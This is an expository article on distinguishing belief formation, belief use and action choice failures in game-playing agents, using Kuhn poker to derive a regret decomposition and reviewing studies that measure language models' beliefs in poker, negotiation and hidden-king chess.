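# Separating failures of belief formation, belief use and action choice in game-playing agents

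## Beliefs, best responses and payoffs in games with hidden information

A game has hidden information when its players must move without seeing everything that affects the result. Poker is the standard example because players can't see each other's hands, but negotiations and hidden-role party games have the same structure. To play such a game well, an agent (a person or a program) has to estimate what it cannot see and choose a move that suits the estimate. It can therefore play badly because its estimate is wrong, because it disregards a good estimate, or because it works out the right move and then makes another. Anyone who wants to repair an agent or predict its behavior needs to know which of these happened. The terms for distinguishing these failures come mostly from game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from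 rewards.

### A hand of Kuhn poker

A three-card poker game is enough to introduce most of the terms. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker to a game small enough that he could compute every optimal strategy. Two players each put one chip, the ante, into the pot and draw one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. The third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player either folds, giving up the ante, or calls by matching the chip, in which case the higher card wins the pot. After a check, the second player can also check, in which case the higher card wins the antes, or bet one chip, in which case the first player must fold or call.

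The *hidden state* is the set of facts that affect the outcome and that the agent cannot observe, which here is the opponent's card. An *observation* is whatever the game reveals to a player at a given moment. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) splits observations into private ones, such as a player's own card, and public ones, such as a bet. Every player receives the public observations and knows that the others received them too. A player's *history* is the sequence of its own observations and moves so far.

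An *information set* groups all the positions that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move. A player who holds the Queen and faces an opening bet is in an information set with two positions, one where the opponent has the Jack and one where it has the King. The whole game has twelve information sets, six for each player (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). A *policy*, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each move at each information set. No policy can call against the Jack and fold against the King, because the player does not know which card the opponent has.

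Now take that Queen, and suppose the opponent always bets a King and bets a Jack half the time. The Jack bets are bluffs. Before the bet, the player with the Queen has no reason to think either card more likely than the other, so each has probability 1/2. A *belief* is a probability distribution of this kind over the hidden state, given what the agent has observed. Bayes' rule revises it when new evidence arrives: multiply the probability of each possibility by the chance that it would have produced the observation, then rescale so that the results sum to one. For the Jack, after a bet,

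$$P(\text{Jack}\mid\text{bet})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1}=\frac13 .$$

This is the *posterior*, the belief that Bayes' rule gives when applied to the rules of the game, the observations and an assumed strategy for the opponent. The posterior can change with the assumed strategy. If the opponent bluffs with a fraction *q* of its Jacks, the posterior for the Jack is *q*/(1 + *q*), which ranges from 0 if the opponent never bluffs to 1/2 if it always does.

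Folding loses the ante, so its payoff is −1. Calling wins 2 chips against a Jack and loses 2 against a King. If the Jack has probability *p*, calling is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 on average. This exceeds the payoff from folding by 4*p* − 1, so calling is better whenever *p* is above 1/4. At the posterior of 1/3, it is better by 1/3 of a chip. Game theorists call a move with the highest expected payoff under a given belief a *best response* to that belief.

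Calling loses 2/3 of a chip on average and folding loses a full chip, so calling is the right move even though the King is twice as likely as the Jack. A player who reduced the belief to the most likely card would act as if facing a King and fold, which is why a belief has to be a whole distribution and not a best guess. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, make the general point that the most probable state can be a plausible basis for action in some cases, but an agent usually has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account.

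The *regret* of a move is how much lower its expected payoff is than that of the best available move. Folding the Queen here has a regret of 1/3, and calling has none. The expectation is over the posterior, not the opponent's actual card, so folding against a King has a regret of 1/3 even though it saves a chip.

### Equilibrium, and why the opponent matters

The bluffing rate of one half was an assumption, and a player often has no record of the opponent from which to estimate this rate. A common substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In Kuhn's solution, the first player may bet with a King at any rate, provided that it bets with a Jack one third as often. When it bets, a player holding the Queen has a posterior of 1/4 for the Jack, so 4*p* − 1 equals zero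 and calling and folding do equally well.

The equilibrium nevertheless requires a player holding the Queen to call one bet in three. At that rate, a player holding the Jack is also indifferent between bluffing and checking. Half the time the opponent has the King, and the bluff loses 2 chips. The other half, the opponent has the Queen and folds two times in three, so the bluff wins 1 chip twice as often as it loses 2, which averages to zero. The bluff is therefore worth −1 overall, the same as checking and losing the ante. When both players follow the equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

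So folding the Queen has no regret against an equilibrium opponent, but a regret of 1/3 of a chip against the opponent who bluffs with half its Jacks. An evaluation that scores an agent's belief or move therefore has to fix an opponent strategy first, and many use a computed equilibrium. The usual method for small games is counterfactual regret minimisation, which plays the game against itself many times and shifts the policy at each information set towards the moves that would have most improved its earlier results. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average of its policies converges to an equilibrium.

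### Splitting the estimate from the move

Reinforcement learning researchers usually start from a single agent in an uncertain world. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes such a world by its possible states, the agent's actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, the probability of each observation, and the reward for each action. The agent sees the observations but not the state, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

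Kuhn poker is a POMDP for one player when the other player's policy is fixed. The opponent's card is part of the state, and the opponent's policy helps determine the POMDP's probabilities. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this holds only while the opponent's policy stays fixed. If both players are learning at once, the probabilities each one faces keep changing.

Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent in a POMDP into two components. A state estimator uses Bayes' rule to compute a new belief from the previous belief, the last action and the new observation. A policy takes the belief and returns an action. Their example is a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third, where the other three cells look identical. The agent starts in one of those three, with equal probability. It tries to step east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and does not see the goal. Its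 belief over the four cells becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt to step east, still with no goal in sight, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent is probably at the far end. To infer this, the agent had to remember both steps and treat not seeing the goal as evidence of where it was.

A correctly computed belief is also a *sufficient statistic* for the history, meaning that nothing else in the record of past moves and observations would help the agent collect more reward. Researchers can therefore test separately whether the belief fits the evidence and whether the move fits the belief.

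### What a result leaves open

Most evaluations of game-playing programs report how much or how often the program wins. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) object in *Instrumenting Failure* that a win rate does not show what an agent did at each decision, because poor decisions still win some hands under uncertainty.

Payoffs are a weak signal of mistakes, as the Queen shows. Suppose a program always moves second and folds the Queen to every opening bet by the opponent who bluffs with half its Jacks. It holds the Queen in one deal out of three, and the opponent bets in three quarters of those deals, so the program makes this mistake in a quarter of all hands and loses an average of 1/12 of a chip per hand. Calling is correct but still loses two times in three, so one lost hand is almost no evidence of a mistake. A call returns either +2 or −2 chips, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so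 it takes roughly 130 of these decisions, or some 500 hands, before the advantage of calling is twice its standard error.

Playing more hands would make the measured loss more precise but would not explain it. Suppose the program puts the probability of the Jack at 1/10. Given that belief, calling is 0.6 of a chip worse than folding, so it folds. This is a belief formation failure, because the estimate is wrong but the reasoning from it to the move is sound. Another program might correctly estimate 1/3 but fold anyway because it always folds a middling card to a bet, which is a belief use failure. A third might rank calling above folding but output the fold because it mixed up the labels of the two options, which is an action choice failure. All three programs lose the same 1/12 of a chip per hand and make the same moves in this position, so even a complete log of those moves would not be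 enough to tell them apart.

Good moves are just as ambiguous. Calling is the best response to any belief that gives the Jack a probability above 1/4, so a program that put it at 9/10 would still call correctly, even though that estimate is badly mistaken. Distinguishing this program from one that got the hand right throughout requires measuring the belief separately from the move.

### Where an agent's belief might be

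How hard that measurement is depends on how the agent works. Most reinforcement learning agents have no component that anybody designed to hold a belief. Computing one requires the transition and observation probabilities, which the agent usually does not know, and even with them the calculation is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. For these reasons, as Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, explain, practical algorithms learn a function straight from the history. A typical design uses a recurrent neural network, which reads observations and actions one at a time and updates a vector of numbers that serves as its memory. From that vector it computes a value for each available move, the total reward it expects to follow, and the agent plays the move with the highest value.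 (The literature on neural networks calls the memory vector a "hidden state" as well; it belongs to the network and has nothing to do with the opponent's card.)

Such an agent, trained on Kuhn poker, could learn to call with the Queen at exactly the right times without outputting a probability that its opponent holds the Jack. In theory this doesn't hurt its play, since the true value of a move depends on the history only through the belief. But a researcher who wants to know what the agent inferred from the opponent's bet has to look in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers that its units compute.

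Some game programs compute beliefs because their search depends on them. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced one of these, ReBeL. AlphaZero had mastered chess and Go by combining a learned estimate of how good a position is with a search through possible continuations. That method fails in poker, where a betting sequence alone does not have a unique value, because a bet's value depends on how often the player would have made it with other cards. ReBeL therefore evaluates *public belief states*, which combine the public history with a probability distribution over each player's possible private information. Garrido-Merchán works one out for Kuhn poker. If the first player always checks a Jack or a Queen and checks a King two times in three, then after a check an onlooker should give the Jack, Queen and King probabilities of 0.375,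 0.375 and 0.25. A second player who holds the Queen can rule that card out, which leaves 0.6 for the Jack and 0.4 for the King. A program of this type represents its belief as a list of numbers that a researcher can print and compare with the correct probabilities, although the accuracy of those numbers depends on the policies that the program assumes.

Researchers can also ask language models for their beliefs directly. Kingston and colleagues had three models play five small games, including Kuhn poker. At every decision, they prompted the model for a move and then, in a separate call that did not show the move, for its probabilities over the opponent's hidden state. The answer is a *stated belief*. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, asked their models similar questions and also trained a *probe*, a small statistical model that predicts the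 hidden facts of the game from the language model's activations just before it moves. The probe's prediction is a *decoded belief*. The stated and decoded beliefs can differ for the same model at the same decision, and either may differ from the estimate that produced the move.

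## The three failures defined, and how a loss is divided among them

Telling the three failures apart requires four pieces of information about a decision: the posterior *m* that the agent's evidence supports, the belief *b* that the agent holds, the move *v* that it ranks highest, and the move *a* that it plays.

A belief formation failure is a difference between *b* and *m*. Since *m* depends on an assumed strategy for the opponent, the researcher has to assume one that the agent had reason to expect. A player who knows nothing about the opponent's bluffing habits makes no error if it doesn't arrive at 1/3 for the Jack. In the basic setting of Kingston and colleagues, for example, the language models did not see earlier hands, so they could not learn how a particular opponent bet.

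A belief use failure means that the agent does not rank its moves by their expected payoff under *b*. Only the top of the ranking affects play, so the practical test is whether *v* is a best response to *b*. The test does not depend on *m*, so a player with a very inaccurate belief can pass it.

An action choice failure occurs when *a* is not the move the agent ranks highest. Random sampling alone can cause one, because a language model that samples its answer in proportion to the scores it gives the options will sometimes output the lower-scored move, even when its belief and ranking are sound.

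### Faults that look similar

Some faults resemble these three but need different repairs. Memory loss is the closest to a belief formation failure. In the corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent that has tried twice to step east should assign a probability of 0.736 to the far end. If it forgets the first attempt, it will assign 0.45, which is correct by Bayes' rule for the one attempt it remembers. To separate the two faults, a researcher can compute one posterior from everything the agent observed and another from what remains in its memory. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that language model agents lose evidence in this way when a long record no longer fits in the prompt and the software cuts or summarises it.

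An agent's goal may also differ from what the researcher scores. Folding the Queen loses one chip for certain, while calling wins or loses two. Suppose a player correctly believes the opponent holds the Jack with probability 1/3, but regards losing two chips as more than two and a half times as bad as losing one. Folding is then the better move given the player's own preferences. A researcher who counts chips will record a use failure, but teaching this player more probability will not change its play.

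For this reason Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, treat preference as separate from belief and from the mechanism that turns the two into an action. They estimate a model's preferences from the moves it makes in a small maze. In such estimates, a consistent misuse of beliefs can look like an unusual preference, because the same moves are evidence for both. Stating the payoffs in the instructions helps only if the agent understands them. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) lists misunderstanding of the task as a possible contributor to every other kind of loss.

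Poor exploration shows up over a series of hands. A player who always folds the Queen never sees which bets were bluffs and can judge only from how often the opponent bets. If the player gives the Jack a probability of 0.2, calling is on average 0.2 of a chip worse than folding, so folding is right if only this hand counts. But a call also reveals the opponent's card. If the opponent turns out to bluff with every Jack, the correct probability is 1/2, and every later call is worth one chip more on average than a fold. Whether the early fold was a mistake therefore depends on whether the researcher's payoffs include the later hands. Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's stones, was the only one of the five games used by Kingston and colleagues that let them measure how well a model traded immediate advantage for information.

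Finally, an agent can choose a move but be unable to carry it out. The corridor agent may correctly choose to step east, but the floor carries it west. Language model agents depend on a parser, software that extracts the move from the model's text. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that the parser can fail on malformed text, and that the system then typically retries or plays a default move. If the default is to fold, the log will contain a fold that the model never chose. Kingston and colleagues checked for such substitutions and found none.

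### The identity

Let $U_m(x)$ be the expected payoff of move *x* under the posterior *m*. Let $x_m$ be a best response to *m* and $x_b$ a best response to the agent's belief *b*. Then

$$U_m(x_m)-U_m(a)=\underbrace{U_m(x_m)-U_m(x_b)}_{\text{formation}}+\underbrace{U_m(x_b)-U_m(v)}_{\text{use}}+\underbrace{U_m(v)-U_m(a)}_{\text{choice}} .$$

The left side is the regret of the move played. On the right, $U_m(x_b)$ and $U_m(v)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The equation is therefore an identity that holds for any agent for which *b* and *v* exist.

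Every payoff in the decomposition is an expectation under *m*, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing a move. The formation term therefore cannot be negative, since no move does better under *m* than $x_m$. The use term can be negative if *b* is wrong, because the move that looks best under *b* may then be worse than the move the agent ranks first. The choice term is negative whenever a slip replaces the move the agent ranks first with a better one. If *b* is correct, the use term cannot be negative, but the choice term still can.

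In the Queen's position, calling beats folding by 4*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of the Jack. A belief error lowers the expected payoff only if it puts *p* on the wrong side of 1/4. The loss is then the absolute value of 4*p* − 1 at the true posterior, which is always less than four times the error in *p*. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) proves a bound of this kind for an agent that makes a long series of decisions, always maximising expected payoff under an inaccurate belief. The possible loss grows with the error and with the weight the agent gives to future payoffs.

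A call with the Queen ends the hand, so its payoff is easy to compute. In longer games, a move's payoff also depends on what both players do afterwards, so the researcher has to make an assumption about later play. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic games for language models, assumes equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. Under this assumption, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a move with zero regret 99% of the time, while most other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% on the hardest games. These figures concern only the left side of the identity. Zero regret could result from all three terms on the right being zero or from errors that cancel.

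### Four players with the same Queen

Four players each hold the Queen against the same opponent as before, who bluffs with half its Jacks. Folding has a regret of 1/3 of a chip. Players A, B and C fold for the same reasons as the three programs in the earlier example: A has a mistaken belief about the Jack, B has a correct belief but ranks folding first, and C ranks calling first but folds. The fourth player, D, shares A's mistaken belief but ranks calling first and calls.

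| Player | Belief in the Jack | Best response to belief | Ranked first | Played | Formation | Use | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | fold | fold | fold | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | call | fold | fold | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | call | call | fold | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.1 | fold | call | call | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

D makes two errors and loses nothing. (If D had ranked folding first and called by a slip, the −1/3 would be counted under choice.) Someone who judged D only by its results would see nothing to fix, yet repairing only its ranking would make D fold and lose 1/3 of a chip. D's good result also depends on this opponent, because if the opponent stopped bluffing and D kept calling, each call would lose one chip more than a fold.

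Other ways of dividing a loss avoid negative terms but can count a mistaken estimate as a failure of execution. *TTSE* (2026), a framework for agents that keep improving while they run, splits an agent's excess loss into two parts. Representation regret is the part that no policy could remove, given how the agent represents its situation, and execution regret is the rest. Neither can be negative, because both are measured against the best result achievable with a given amount of information, not against what the agent takes to be best. If player A reports 0.1 every time it is in this position, a policy free to reinterpret the number could learn to call whenever the report is 0.1. A's loss of 1/3 would then count as execution regret, even though A's only mistake was its estimate.

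The benchmark in *TTSE* is also an oracle that observes the true condition. With the Queen, an oracle that could see the opponent's card would call against the Jack and fold against the King, averaging 0. A player who cannot see that card can average −2/3 at best, so by this benchmark even a faultless player would have 2/3 of a chip of representation regret. For agents that cannot see the hidden state, *m* is the fairer standard.

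### Ties, mixtures and agents without beliefs

Kuhn's equilibrium opponent has the Jack with probability 1/4, so calling and folding have the same expected value, and all three terms are zero whatever the player believes, prefers or does. Even a player who is certain that the opponent has the Jack, or certain of the King, has no expected loss. The researcher therefore cannot detect a belief formation failure from regret in this position and has to compare *b* with *m* directly.

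Use failures can also occur without losing any chips on average. Kingston and colleagues count a move as consistent if it is a best response, including a tied one, to the belief the model states. If a model states a probability of 0.26 that its opponent holds the Jack, calling is the only best response, by 0.04 of a chip. Folding would contradict the stated belief but lose nothing on average against an equilibrium opponent. Across all the Kuhn poker decisions in their study, 78% to 83% of each model's moves were within 0.01 of the best available payoff, assuming equilibrium play. Only 52% to 67% were best responses to the stated belief, compared with 50% for random moves.

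Even the tie depends on which of Kuhn poker's many equilibria serves as the reference. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which concerns a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play, uses the one in which the first player bets every King and a third of its Jacks. In the equilibrium at the other extreme, the first player never bets, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero when a player with a Queen faces a bet, and *m* is undefined. Kingston and colleagues handle positions that their equilibrium never reaches by adding a small probability of a random move. If the first player bets only by accident, that player is as likely to hold a Jack as a King. *m* is then 1/2, and folding has a regret of one chip, compared with zero under the equilibrium that *AlphaExploitem* uses.

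Equilibrium play also requires a player holding the Queen to call one bet in three, but the definitions so far do not cover this rate. Calling and folding have equal value, so a player who always folds passes every test. Yet an opponent who noticed could bluff with every Jack and lose half a chip on average instead of a whole one. The player's own payoffs do not favor any calling rate. Rasmusen (2005) shows where such rates come from in a game between a government that may give aid and a pauper who may look for work. In equilibrium the pauper works 20% of the time, because at that rate the government's payoffs make it indifferent between giving aid and withholding it. A player can therefore hold the right belief, value both moves correctly and still mix them at the wrong rate. Detecting this error requires measuring how often the player makes each move over many hands.

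An agent may also have no separate belief. A table with one entry for each of Kuhn poker's twelve information sets could contain the line "Queen, facing a bet: call", which is the best play against the opponent who bluffs half its Jacks. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an agent can play optimally without an explicit model of the other player. The table's regret is well defined, but the formation and use terms are not, because there is no *b* to put into the identity.

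Sobotka and colleagues found a hint that language models sometimes play this way. Their models played repeated matrix games, in which both players choose at once and a table gives the payoffs, against an opponent of one of two types. In one version the types differed only in their payoffs, so identifying the opponent meant working out how each type would play. Probes recovered the type least well in this version, but the larger models chose the best response most often in it. The researchers suggest that the models may have acted directly on the opponent's past moves and the payoffs. The versions also differed in how much the prompt told the models about the opponent's strategy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

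### The order of correction

The identity works backwards from the move, correcting the slip first, then the ranking, then the belief. A different order can give a different answer. Suppose that Player A, besides giving the Jack 0.1, folds every Queen to a bet out of habit. The table still assigns the whole 1/3 to formation, because folding is the best response to 0.1. If we correct the belief first, A still folds from habit and gains nothing. A calls and gains 1/3 only when we remove the habit too, so this order attributes the 1/3 to use. Either fault alone is enough to cause the fold, so the entire gain is attributed to whichever fault is repaired last. Averaging over the two orders would assign 1/6 to each fault, although repairing just one of them would gain nothing.

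Player D's terms also change, in a way that depends on facts not in the table. If D calls with every Queen out of habit, correcting its belief and then its ranking has no effect at either step, so both terms are zero. D may instead have the comparison backwards, calling when the Jack seems unlikely and folding when it seems likely. Raising its belief to 1/3 would then make it fold and lose 1/3 of a chip, which correcting the ranking would win back.

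Correcting the belief first requires knowing what the agent would do with a belief it does not have, which usually means intervening on the agent. The identity is more practical because it needs only *b*, *v* and *a* as they were at the time. However, its formation term measures only how much a player would lose by acting perfectly on the agent's belief, and does not predict how much the agent itself would gain from a better one.

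### Why studies often measure use and choice together

Many experiments estimate *b* and record *a* but never observe *v*. They can therefore compute only $U_m(x_b)-U_m(a)$, the sum of the use and choice terms. Riemer and colleagues, for instance, compare the regret of a model's actual play with that of a computed best response to its predictions, and the difference contains both kinds of failure. The gaps that Sobotka and colleagues and Okcu and colleagues compute from decoded beliefs also contain both. The literature uses the term *knowing-doing gap* for agents that state a correct belief or plan and then act against it, and this term also covers both kinds of failure.

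A poor estimate of *b* also makes it harder to tell the failures apart. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that when a model's move doesn't match its stated belief, the model may have ignored that belief or acted on a different one that it did not state. In the second case, what looks like a use failure could be a formation failure, or no failure at all.

Research on human decisions has the same gap. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* distinguishes losses from a wrong prior, from misreading the evidence and from updating incorrectly, all of which belong to belief formation. It groups all later losses into a single "optimization loss", which includes failures to identify the best option, lapses of attention and inaccurate responses. The paper leaves open under what conditions an experiment can estimate each loss.

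Experiments on perception have gone further in separating errors of inference from errors of response. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* models people who judge sequences of tilted patterns. In the model, each pattern adds a little noise to the person's belief, but selecting a response adds noise only once, so longer sequences should increase inference noise and leave response noise unchanged. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* attributes 92.6% of people's losses in a visual search task to imprecise computation when they could view the display for as long as they liked, but only about a third when the display was brief. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, however, leaves open whether the variability in its participants' choices came from inference or from action selection.

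With artificial agents, a researcher can sometimes observe *v*. If a reinforcement learning agent computes a value for every move, the researcher can read its ranking directly. Okcu and colleagues interrupted a language model's written reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. At the last of these points, the forced choice matched the final move in all 1,276 decisions. The preferred move had changed six times on average before it settled. Measuring *v* at the end of the reasoning would therefore attribute the whole combined loss to use, while measuring it earlier could attribute part of that loss to choice.

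## Belief formation: testing whether an agent's belief fits its evidence

An agent can choose the right move even when its belief is wrong, so a test for belief formation failures has to compare the agent's belief *b* directly with the posterior *m*. This requires a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

### Distance from the posterior

The simplest measure is *total variation distance*. Take the difference between the two probabilities of each possible state, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

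$$\mathrm{TV}(b,m)=\tfrac12\sum_s |b(s)-m(s)| .$$

In the earlier example of a first player who checks a King only two times in three, an onlooker who sees a check should give the Jack, Queen and King probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. An onlooker who ignores the check leaves all three at 1/3. The differences are 0.042, 0.042 and 0.083, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.083. This is how much probability the onlooker would have to move from the King to the other two cards to correct the belief. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any single event. The distance ranges from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with no state to which both give positive probability.

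Another common measure, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, adds up *m*(*s*) ln(*m*(*s*)/*b*(*s*)) over the states. It is infinite when *b* gives zero to a state to which *m* gives a positive probability. Suppose a player with the Queen rules out the Jack after a bet, when the posterior is 1/3. The Jack's term then divides by zero, which makes the divergence and any average that includes it infinite. Such a harsh penalty makes some sense, because Bayes' rule multiplies, so no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. But an agent that writes "0" may only have rounded down a small number. Replacing the zero with a small number avoids the infinity but makes the result depend on the replacement. Using 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.91, while 0.0001 gives 2.43. The total variation distance is about 0.32 or 0.33 either way. A third measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is always finite because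 it compares each belief with the average of the two, which is zero only where both are zero.

### Scoring a belief against the truth

In many games nobody can compute *m*, but the hidden state comes to light afterwards. The *Brier score* of a stated probability *p* is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the Jack really has a probability of 1/3, a player who states *p* scores on average

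$$\tfrac13(1-p)^2+\tfrac23p^2=\left(p-\tfrac13\right)^2+\tfrac29 .$$

The best a player can do is state 1/3, which still gives a score of 2/9 on average because the player cannot see the card. A Brier score therefore means little on its own, and researchers usually compare it with the score of a baseline, such as a player who assigns equal probability to every possibility.

An agent is *calibrated* if the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. This is a weaker requirement than fitting the evidence. Against the opponent who bets every King and half the Jacks, a player with the Queen could ignore the betting and always give the Jack a probability of 1/2. The player would be perfectly calibrated, because the opponent holds the Jack half the time. But the correct probability is 1/3 after a bet, and 1 after a check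 because this opponent never checks a King.

### The size and direction of an update

A belief can be wrong because the agent started with a wrong prior or because it misread the evidence. Measuring the change in belief separates these two errors, and the calculation is easiest in odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation is in one state than in the other. This opponent bets a Jack half as often as a King, so a bet halves the odds of a Jack against a King, from 1:1 to 1:2.

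If the evidence should halve a player's odds, a player that went from 1:1 to 1:9, a probability of 0.1, moved in the right direction but too far. On a logarithmic scale, its update was about 3.2 times the correct size. Another player might start at a probability of 0.2 and end at 0.11. It correctly halved its odds, from 1:4 to 1:8, so its final belief is wrong only because its prior was wrong.

Over many decisions, a researcher can also correlate the agent's updates with the Bayesian ones. If the agent's updates are always three times too large on the logarithmic scale, the correlation is perfect, and dividing the updates by three would correct them. A correlation near zero is worse, because the size of the agent's updates then barely depends on the strength of the evidence.

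### Which opponent the posterior assumes

Whether a belief is correct depends on the opponent. After a bet, the probability that the opponent holds the Jack is 1/4 if they play the equilibrium strategy, but 1/2 if they bluff with every Jack. A player who states 1/2 is 0.25 away from the equilibrium posterior but exactly right about an opponent who always bluffs. If the player is facing that opponent, scoring its belief against the equilibrium posterior penalises it for having learned the opponent's habits.

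One solution is to tell the agent what to assume. When Kingston and colleagues asked for beliefs in their five games, they told the models to assume an unexploitable opponent. The models' answers were still 0.25 to 0.29 from the equilibrium posterior, farther than those of a player who never updated. Another solution is to script the opponent's behavior. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark for language models, does this and can therefore compute an exact posterior over the opponent's type from the prior, the script and the record of prices, actions and messages.

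### Beliefs about cards and about players

A researcher can also compute several posteriors and see which one the agent's beliefs resemble. Ilanyan and Jain did this for Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 open-weight model, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper. They compared 1,084 of the model's beliefs in two-player poker with two posteriors. One used only the cards, counting the hands the opponent could hold, and the other also used the opponent's betting. The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, but only by 0.014 in Jensen-Shannon distance, which is weak evidence that it neglected the betting.

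Their other results are much clearer. The model gave weak ("trash") hands a probability of 17%, while the Bayesian calculation gave 66%. That difference alone puts the total variation distance at 0.49 or more. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, meaning that the model underrated the probability of a common kind of hand. Its updates were also 3 to 6 times too large, and their correlation with the Bayesian updates was only about 0.06, so the Bayesian updates explain less than 1% of the variation in the model's updates. Shrinking the updates would make the model less erratic but no better at telling strong evidence from weak.

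A player can also have beliefs about an opponent's habits, which are hidden too. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seated six language models at Texas Hold'em tables with five programs that played fixed styles, from a cautious player that seldom bet to a "maniac" that bet aggressively with hands of any strength. After each hand, the models updated a profile of every opponent, scoring five traits, such as aggressiveness and bluffing, from 0 to 1. A trait score has no obvious posterior to compare it with, so the researchers ranked the five programs by the model's score and by a statistic of their actual play, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical.

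The models' aggressiveness scores had a correlation with raising (or with not folding) of 0.9 for five of the models and 0.7 for GPT-4.1 mini. Results were weaker and less consistent for the tendency to stay in a hand until the players show their cards. Llama 4 Maverick's correlation was only 0.3, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the highest scores to the programs that folded most.

These correlations may overstate how good the beliefs are. With five opponents, a correlation of 0.9 means that one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, but for each model and trait the researchers chose the statistic from a list that gave the strongest correlation. The models also received summaries of each opponent's behaviour, so the task was partly to translate statistics into trait scores. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores, so a model that scored the five programs 0.51, 0.52,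 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55 in the right order would get a perfect correlation.

It is also uncertain whether the models used these profiles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed a single trait score, left the rest of the prompt alone and asked for the move again. Changing the aggressiveness score altered 15% to 32% of moves, depending on the model, while rerunning the unchanged prompt altered 15% to 29%. The researchers argue that the moves changed in the expected direction, but Qwen3-32B raised about 4 percentage points more often whether they increased or decreased the score.

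### Finding a hidden king

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant that adds hidden information. A player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and can later transfer it again. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, a language model returned a move, its probabilities for the opposing pieces it considered most likely to be royal, and a single combined probability for the rest. The software recorded which piece was royal throughout the game, so Joshi could score these beliefs without computing a posterior.

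Over two batches of games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, captured 62 pieces that it had given a probability of at least 0.5 of being royal. Only one of them was royal, whereas at least 31 would have been if the model's probabilities had been calibrated for such captures. Its Brier score on captures was about seven times that of a baseline that treated all the opponent's pieces as equally likely to be royal, and almost all of the difference came from these confident captures.

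However, captures are a biased sample. The opponent, a program, transferred royal status when its royal piece came under attack, so a piece the model could capture was less likely than others to be royal. Joshi therefore also scored every piece the model named on every turn, excluding the opening moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is still royal. The model again did worse than the baseline, by 0.059 in one batch and 0.070 in the other.

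No method Joshi tried reliably beat the baseline, including a hand-built tracker. A predictor given the information that a transfer had just happened could put the new royal piece among its top three guesses 83% of the time, but the program timed most transfers almost at random. The evidence therefore supported a belief spread over many pieces, yet the model mistakenly stated a concentrated one. Winning could hide this mistake. In one game, the model gave 70% and 20% to two squares and nothing to a third, then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary chess reasons and won because that piece was royal.

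Other models did better on confident captures, though the samples are too small to rank them. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 (and 4 of 10 when it could write longer answers), and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8.

The result for Flash-Lite also depends on how the researcher asks. In a follow-up, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, Joshi (2026) ran new games with the original set-up and again found the model worse than the baseline, by 0.053. With a rebuilt set-up on the same day, the deficit fell to 0.010, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rebuilt set-up differed in six ways, including a separate request for the belief and more reasoning before the answer, and Joshi could not determine which of them mattered. Under the same set-up, Gemini 3.7 Flash beat the baseline by 0.013 and GPT-5.6 by 0.007. The figure of 1 in 62 therefore comes from a single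 small model with the original set-up.

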